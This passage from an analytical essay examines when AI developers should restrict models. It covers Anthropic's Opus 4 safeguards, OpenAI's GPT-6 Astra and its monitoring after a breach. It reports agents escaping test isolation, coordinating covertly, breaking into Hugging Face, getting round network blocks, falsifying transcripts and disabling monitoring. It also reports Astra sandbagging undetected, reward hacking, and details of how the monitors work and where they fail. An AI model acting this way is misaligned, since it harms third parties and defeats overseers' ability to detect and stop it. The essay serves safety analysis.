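| 120 (dangerous) | 66% | 100% | 100% |

Waiting for proof almost never restricts a harmless model, but it misses nearly three-quarters of the models at 110. The "cannot rule out" rule catches almost all of those but also restricts most harmless models close to the threshold. The margin restricts many harmless models further from it.

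A margin gives the developer lead time. Users may find better ways to use a model after its release, and safeguards take time to build. If models gain 5 points a month and the safeguards take four months, the developer needs a margin of 20 points on top of the allowance for measurement error.

The choice of rule also affects whether developers have reason to test well. If the test's errors double, a developer who waits for proof will restrict a model at 110 only 14% of the time instead of 27%, so poor testing makes a release easier. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the same doubling raises the chance of restricting a harmless model at 80 from 34% to 73%, which gives the developer a reason to improve the test.

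Nobody can rule anything out completely, so the second rule needs a probability threshold. In this example, it means acting on a probability of about 5%, which makes sense if the restriction's drawbacks are small compared with the harm it could prevent. A narrow request filter may meet that condition when an indefinite halt to development would not.

Anthropic's policy has combined the second and third rules. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its baseline safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The first version, from 2023, set the margin at a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because its methods couldn't confidently predict that far ahead.

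### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the relevant threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

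Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

The evidence was ambiguous in one experiment, in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon and experts graded the plans. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 gives a score of 25% for people with only the internet and 63% for people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards. The second score is 2.53 times the first, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the threshold for ASL-3. But the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points. A true score of 50% to 76% would put the ratio between 2.0 and 3.0, so it could have been above the threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, the same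 calculation gives 1.2 to 2.1. On this evidence, a developer who waited for proof would have restricted neither model, and one who used the "cannot rule out" rule would have restricted only Opus 4, as Anthropic did.

The main protection was a set of smaller AI systems that scanned requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, to make the model's weights harder to steal. It warned that the filters would sometimes block legitimate requests, and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted.

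Anthropic never removed the protections from its leading models. By February 2026 it required ASL-3 for every model roughly as capable as Opus 4 or more capable, including four later ones. It still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed, because it could not tell whether a model that did well on tests would be as helpful in a real project lasting months. Experts also disagreed about how much such a project depends on practical skill that people can't learn from text.

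Anthropic had said what finding would end the measure, but that finding was very hard to produce. In its explanation of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) writes that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Newer models also made the original question less important. Anthropic now decides whether a model needs ASL-3 mostly by comparing its automated test results with those of earlier models, and saves the expensive experiments for weaker models. Opus 4 has become the reference point for later models, although nobody has established whether it crossed the threshold.

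WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying in September 2026 that Opus 4 and another 2025 model were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This does not show that the precaution was unnecessary, because the threshold behind ASL-3 concerned novices.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where people gave feedback to train the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Any estimate of how much the filters reduced risk has to account for this large gap.

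### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 but soon got a clearer answer. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

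OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

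On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

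The "cannot rule out" rule worked well here, because if OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have developed a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls for another 25 days. But the confirmation doesn't show that the controls prevented an attack. Two cases, Opus 4 and Astra, are also too few to estimate how often models that developers "cannot rule out" have in fact crossed the threshold.

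OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. In the 2025 version of its framework, it had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards, though it also expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. By September it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient. In tests with requests designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol, and there were other filters as a backup. OpenAI also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. These precautions may well be adequate, but OpenAI made that judgment itself and stood to gain from the release.

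### How tests miss dangerous abilities

Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because someone else may get better results from the same model. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best (elicitation), such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But a model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will probably fail a single trial, while an attacker who can recognise a good answer has an 88% chance of getting at least one in 20 tries.

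OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also tries to test a version that rarely refuses, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. Outside testers who have only the public version, or only a few days, can easily miss abilities that a patient attacker would find.

Some tests also depend on very few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, could not replace the rare expertise needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon. The finding rested mostly on the model's failures in tests run with human experts. There may have been fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. If nine independent testers all fail to get dangerous help, the success rate per tester could still be as high as 28%, by the calculation behind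 the rule of three.

A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations without getting caught, it was able to, and the monitors that read its written reasoning did not detect it. This shows that Astra can hide an ability, though not that it does so without instructions. It also makes it less likely that the same monitors would notice if it did. OpenAI's framework allows evaluators to either find a testing method that defeats the deception or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. The second option will lead to restrictions on a larger number of harmless models.

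### The biology trial

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with Astra. More often, the test covers only the part of a dangerous task that the model does well. Every model in Anthropic's February 2026 comparison beat human experts on a multiple-choice virology test, but making a virus takes other skills that such a test doesn't measure.

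Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped people with physical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for eight weeks in mid-2025 and asked them to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without their safety filters.

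Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but even this difference could have been due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

This result is much less alarming than that of Anthropic's planning experiment, in which Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.5. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. Writing a good plan evidently didn't make people much better at handling cells and DNA. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices didn't know enough to notice.

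The 2025 precautions may still have been necessary. The trial had only nine successes in total, so its results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

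A modest effect could still matter. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack costing a trillion dollars from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000, the expected loss would rise by $400 million a year, which would pay for a lot of filtering.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. But they could work only four hours a day, had just four hours of training in using AI, and were mostly ordinary students. An attacker who spent a year on the project might get more out of the same models. The average student's performance is also weak evidence of what a rare person who is both skilled and determined could do.

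The results appeared nine months after Anthropic's decision, when more capable models were already available. The trial is a good reason to lower estimates of how much mid-2025 models helped the average novice, but whether the precaution was reasonable depends on what Anthropic knew in May 2025, when nobody had run a trial of this size.

### Does behaviour in a simulation predict behaviour outside it?

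Developers also test what a model tends to do. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Holding back an update deprives users of less than holding back a new kind of model, because they still have the previous version. But the soundness of the decision depended on how reliable the tests were, and different tests of a model's conduct can give conflicting results.

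Evaluations of GPT-6 Astra gave conflicting results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built simulations from the hardest tasks in the same cyber evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from its own simulations. Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the assigned task. The Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters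 switched off.

Both results could be correct. OpenAI counted attempts, while the Institute counted completed attacks, and Astra is a much better hacker. For example, if Sol tried in 60% of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those, it would complete an attack in 6% of runs. Astra could try in only 30% of runs and still complete an attack in 29% if it nearly always succeeded. OpenAI had also concentrated on training Astra to respect security restrictions, and the effect of that training may not have carried over to situations that looked different.

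Neither figure is an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. The test could understate the risk if the model recognises the simulation and behaves well because it is being watched, or overstate it if the model attacks because it treats the simulation as a game in which nobody can get hurt. Testers usually can't tell which is happening, so they don't know whether to adjust the figures up or down.

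OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems in July, so the behaviour isn't confined to simulations. Rare opportunities can also come up often if enough people use a model. Suppose people give a model 10 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 offers a similar chance to attack. If the model acted as it did in the Institute's simulations, it would complete 29 attacks a day. Even if the real rate were a hundredth of that, there would be about two a week. The Institute's result therefore supports keeping the filters on and limiting access to Astra's cyber abilities, even though nobody knows the real rate.

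More realistic tests would help. OpenAI also ran Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' coding work, and Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The simulation gives better evidence about everyday conduct, but it may include few of the unusual situations in which a model would do the most damage.

### Compute thresholds

Regulators can't examine every model in this detail, so some laws start with a cruder sign, the amount of computation used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

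A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, despite its size, doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Computation is a convenient sign because developers can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to evaluate. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the European threshold. Using 17 trillion tokens would put it just over, although the two models would be nearly the same.

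Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the amount of computation is a poor guide to risk, because the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly. Better training methods let small models match older large ones. Developers can also improve a model by training it on a larger one's answers, or by letting it do more computation when it is in use, which the threshold doesn't count. Over time, a fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models. It will also catch more harmless ones, because cheaper chips let more developers train above it.

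These objections are strong against banning models on the basis of computation alone, but weaker against using computation as a first-stage screen, which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended the same year. Suppose that 40 models exceed the threshold and 4 of them are dangerous. If each evaluation costs $1 million, developers spend $36 million evaluating harmless models, or $9 million for each dangerous one. That is cheap if a disaster would cost billions. Banning all 40 would deprive people of 36 useful models. Screening can tolerate many false positives when the follow-up is mild, as it is in lung screening.

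The burden on developers of harmless models still depends on what the law requires after the first stage. Reports and evaluations are a small expense for a company that can afford such a large training run, but a bigger one for a university or non-profit. The presumption may also be hard to rebut for the most capable models, since Anthropic couldn't establish that Opus 4 was harmless even with full access to it. It should be easier to rebut for a model that uses a lot of computation but performs badly on dangerous tasks.

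### The costs of restriction

Restricting a model limits people who would have used it well. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's use of tools outside the company, which takes significant computing power.

Restricting a model can also harm security. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during a test, and OpenAI began reporting them to the people who could fix them. While defenders wait for such a model, flaws stay unfixed, and an attacker with a similar model could use them. A delay can therefore allow some of the kind of damage it is meant to prevent, and a developer should count this as a reason against delaying. Whether a delay helps more than it harms depends on how soon attackers will get a comparable model and how long defenders need to fix the flaws.

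Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 "reasonable". Delaying a whole model or pausing development is a far greater burden, and a developer that does either alone may fall behind its competitors.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

This was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but not an unconditional pause.

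Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Suppose five companies each account for a fifth of the risk. If one pauses and the other four take over its customers and researchers, the total risk may hardly fall. The company that paused also loses its market position, which it would keep if everyone paused together. Pausing alone may therefore reduce risk less than a joint pause would, relative to what the companies give up.

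Anthropic also blamed the ambiguity of its tests. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it kept finding only that models might have crossed one. That was enough reason for Anthropic to add its own safeguards, but a weak argument for asking others to do the same. Governments had moved slowly, and some protections planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

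Critics saw the change as a broken promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A commenter on the post cites an earlier statement that developers would delay "if needed" and finds it strange to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

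The more serious problem is that every company can use Anthropic's argument. If all five refuse to pause alone, nobody pauses, even if all would prefer a joint pause. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

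OpenAI's decision to slow Astra six months later shows that a company can delay a model without waiting for its rivals. But the delay lasted only weeks, so it is weak evidence about whether a company could sustain a long pause.

Anthropic kept a narrower commitment. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors when it has strong evidence that all those with such models have strong safety measures. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. That freedom gives less assurance than a commitment,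 because pausing is likely to be most expensive when it matters most.

Anthropic introduced its filters because it couldn't rule out danger, but it now requires clear evidence about its competitors before any delay. It may never have that evidence in a close race.

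## Acting on alerts while AI models are trained and tested

A model can do harm during testing, even if the developer holds back its release until the results are in. Companies train and test models by running thousands of copies as agents, which write and run code for hours, mostly unwatched. During these runs, a warning sign is usually an alert about something an agent has just done, and the people on shift may have only minutes or hours to decide whether to stop the run. OpenAI's staff faced that decision several times before the Hugging Face breach.

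### The signs before the breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to show who knew what at each point.

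| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who knew | What OpenAI did | What a pause would have held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | One internal team | Nothing that stopped the activity | Research work, including training |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network and used a message board | Responders on call | Advised that the test could continue | One hacking test |
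| 4–5 July | A shared service crashed, and agents turned out to have administrator access to it | Responders, and leaders who didn't know about the message board | Took the service offline and rebuilt it | Hacking tests, which did stop for about two days |
| 7 July | No new sign | The same people | Restarted the hacking tests | The same tests, for longer |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nothing | The same tests |
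| 19 July | Unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Security responders | Stopped the test, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day | The same tests |

In late May, one team at OpenAI had noticed that the company's models were reaching the open internet. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew this at the time, but OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

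A pause in May could have held up training, which is expensive. But continuing could reinforce misbehaviour, because the models were in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. For example, one agent had to recreate a program that it wasn't supposed to see. It found a way to copy the original, and the training rewarded it for a perfect match. OpenAI later found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Counting unauthorised messages between agents would have shown no trend, because they stayed about as common while their content became much more serious.

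The scan that set off the alert on 27 June was weak evidence by itself, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. The message board was much stronger evidence, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. The responders had found both, but they apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the evening before. They found evidence of that only on 5 July.

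Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have cost little. The model that later led the attack was a research prototype that few employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release, so no customers were waiting for it. OpenAI has not said what a pause would have cost. If three lost days would have cost $300,000, a break-in at another company costs everyone involved $50 million, and a pause had an even chance of preventing one, the action threshold is 1.2%, meaning that a pause was worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was higher than that. It probably was, because the agents had already crossed two boundaries. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the staff had some excuse for thinking otherwise. They had no base rate to consult, since OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

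An even chance of a pause preventing the breach may be too generous, because OpenAI did stop the tests a week later and it did little good. Between 5 and 7 July its staff rebuilt the service, blocked the routes that the agents had used and revoked their credentials. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Repairing the service was not enough, because some of the agents had trained while the old message board was running and had learned to look for another. If a pause in June had been as ineffective, with a one-in-ten chance of preventing the breach, the threshold would have been 6%.

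A longer pause in July would have been useful only if people had spent it finding out what the agents were doing. They had the evidence, because they had preserved the service's storage before rebuilding it. The responders on call had known about the message board since 27 June and could have told the leaders responsible for incident response with almost no effort, but OpenAI says the board's existence was "not apparent" to those leaders when the tests restarted.

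There was at least one more sign before the break-in. On 9 July the network controls blocked an agent that was trying to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way round them. A blocked attempt is evidence that an agent is trying to get out, which is easy to miss if the block is counted only as a success for the defences.

OpenAI learned of its role in the break-in at Hugging Face almost by accident. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its data. The alert of 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating, so it might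 have made the connection anyway, but later.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistakes, and only part of it has been independently checked. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

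METR did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes, and it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. Its findings therefore don't confirm who knew what in May and June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it disclosed any important removals there. The investigators had so much material, including about 1,300 very long transcripts, that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

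The two reports explain the agents' motives differently. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers to the test. METR found that the agents could already work out the codes that served as answers, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A monitor that looks only for stolen answers could therefore miss an attack on the scorer.

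METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. Both findings may be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts, but anyone who reviews an agent's own transcript should check it against records the agent can't edit.

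Both investigations found that much of the trouble came from tasks the agents couldn't do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

An impossible task is therefore a useful warning sign, and people can act on it without pausing anything, by removing such tasks or rewarding agents for reporting them. OpenAI also found that agents became over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. That setup might not suit a test of a model's maximum ability, but it would have few drawbacks in most other research.

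### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted after the breach. It applies to the most severe alerts, where the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

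In June the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. On 27 June the responders understood roughly what the agents were doing and judged that it didn't justify stopping. Under the new rule, a test is paused unless the responders can establish that the alert is false. They couldn't have done so in June, because the agents really were using a message board.

It is less clear whether the rule would have applied in June, because it covers only the most severe alerts. Staff who think an agent is harmless can still avoid a pause if they are free to give its alert a lower rating. In August, OpenAI was still writing the severity criteria, which will cover unauthorised coordination between agents.

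A true alert can also lead to an unnecessary pause. An agent might cross a boundary, find nothing of interest and go back to its task. Pausing for such a violation would be the equivalent of overdiagnosis. OpenAI accepts such pauses under this rule, which makes sense if they are short and nobody can tell within half an hour which violations will lead to something worse.

OpenAI says the pause is "expected", while SecurityWeek describes it as a requirement. People still have to carry it out. In August OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. According to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, by late October OpenAI's system could stop affected work automatically in response to critical threats.

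The time limit is short compared with most of the July attack, but some steps took less time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity, so with another 30 minutes for the decision, an agent might have an hour to act. Three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in. But on 11 July, credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the message board for other agents to use only 26 minutes after those systems first disclosed confidential data to an agent.

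A decision to stop that is made in 30 minutes could still take days to carry out without tools for halting tests across the whole company. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models that led the attack, but on 29 July it found another version still running. It is now building such tools, which let responders halt tests by type of test or agent.

### The price of monitoring

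OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with reinforcement learning and tools, and whenever anyone runs GPT-6 Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, though the share varies a lot between types of work.

The 20% is measured against the computing power used by the work OpenAI monitors, not all of the company's computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not say what share of its total computing power that work uses. If monitored work used 30% of a company's computing power, the monitors would add another 6%.

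A company pays this cost every day, whether or not anything goes wrong. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day at $1 each and spends $200,000 a day monitoring them. If ten sessions a day involve serious misbehaviour and the monitors catch nine, each catch costs about $22,000. If serious misbehaviour occurs only once in ten days, each catch costs about $2.2 million at the same catch rate. Either amount could be reasonable for preventing a major break-in, but $2.2 million would be a lot to pay for catching an agent that cheated on a test.

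### False alarms among a million sessions

Staff time may be a tighter limit than computing power. Suppose the same company checks its million daily sessions in two stages. Each stage flags 95% of the serious sessions it checks and 1% of the harmless ones, and the two stages make their mistakes independently.

| | Serious sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
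| Flagged by the first stage | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Flagged by both stages | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Most of the final alerts are false even though each stage correctly clears 99% of harmless sessions. Halving the false positive rate at both stages would cut the number of false alerts from 100 to 25, and about a quarter of alerts would then be true. Raising the sensitivity of both stages from 95% to 99% would barely change the share of alerts that are true, because there are so few serious sessions to find.

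The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made the same base-rate argument in 2000 about software that looks for intruders on computer networks. He concluded that the software's usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms.

Spending half an hour on each of the 109 daily alerts would take about 55 hours, or seven people working eight-hour shifts. If they could clear 90 of the 100 false alerts in time, the 30-minute rule would cause about ten unnecessary pauses a day. Ten pauses hardly matter if each stops only one session, but if each stops a whole training run for two hours, the run will be idle for about 20 hours a day.

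The best response to an unresolved alert is to pause as little of the work as possible, unless there is evidence that other agents are involved. For users of one of its models, OpenAI has a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. Pausing a single session would not have been enough in July, because hundreds of agents were sharing what they learned.

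The stages may also make the same mistakes. If a tenth of the harmless sessions that the first stage flags are always flagged by the second as well, the number of false alerts rises from 100 to about 1,090. Alert fatigue would then be a serious problem, and a company would probably have to loosen the 30-minute rule or stop applying it to most alerts.

OpenAI uses up to four stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes them:

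1. Small classifiers called activation probes examine a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigative agent reconstructs what happened, and can read the agent's full transcript and run code to check it.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it alerts a person.

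The fourth stage probably adds the most independent evidence, because the first three rely mainly on the agent's activity or transcript. Reinforcement learning on the most advanced models skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, which is slower and more expensive than screening with probes first.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the sessions that the probes don't flag, to find out what they miss. This check is sensible, but slow if serious cases are rare. In the invented example, the first stage misses one serious session every two days, so with a 5% sample the second stage would find one about every six weeks. The sample would also send the second stage 49,500 harmless sessions a day. It would wrongly flag about 495 of them, five times as many false alerts as the main system creates. A third stage with the same error rates would reduce the total from about 595 false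 alerts to 6 and still catch between eight and nine of the ten serious sessions, again if its mistakes were independent.

### Replaying the breach

OpenAI's main evidence that its new monitors work is a replay of recorded activity from the July incident. In August it said the monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. According to Business Today, OpenAI added in October that the monitors in the replay raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

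This is good evidence that the monitors can detect what happened in July. Thirty hours would also have been enough time to stop the test, even if people had taken most of a day to agree.

But it is unclear which escape OpenAI was counting from. According to its own timeline, agents were on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed confidential data to them. An alert half an hour after 00:06 would have come more than three days before the disclosure. OpenAI was probably counting from the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its test environment and got past the network controls. Either the monitors did not flag the earlier internet access, or OpenAI did not count it as an escape.

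The test was also easy. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the breach, when it knew what the monitors had to find, and says it used hindsight to get better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records. The test therefore shows little about whether the monitors would catch behaviour that OpenAI hadn't already seen. The size of the attack also made it easier to detect. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of detecting each attacking agent, independently of the others, it would still have a 99.9% chance of detecting at least one of 700. Far fewer agents were involved in the first escape, so size can't fully explain the early alert, but an agent that acts alone will be harder to catch.

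The main problem in July may have been that OpenAI did not monitor its internal tests. If so, running existing monitors would help more than building better detectors. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) were not running in the July evaluations. It also found that the automatic reviewer it already offered to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it tested.

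A replay of one disaster also can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms on ordinary days. The Tribune and Business Today report the replay's warning time but no false positive rate. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Without a rate, outsiders can't estimate how many alerts OpenAI's staff get each day.

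Published test scores can hide large differences in the number of false alerts. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitors by multiplying their sensitivity by their specificity, which gives 0.25 for random guessing. It found that monitors that read only a model's reasoning do much better than monitors that see only its actions. This is useful for designing monitors, but the score treats missed problems and false alerts as equally important. A monitor with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity scores 0.90, the same as the invented two-stage system. With a million sessions a day, the first would raise about 50,000 false alerts and the second about 100.

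For the new monitors to have helped, people would also have had to follow the new rule instead of letting the test continue as they did on 27 June.

Future agents may behave differently because of the monitors. In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened some of its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A replay of July can't test for this, because those agents had no such monitors to get round. Simulated attacks and outside testers can test for it better. RBC-Ukraine reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's safety systems for three weeks and found several weaknesses.

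### The September incident

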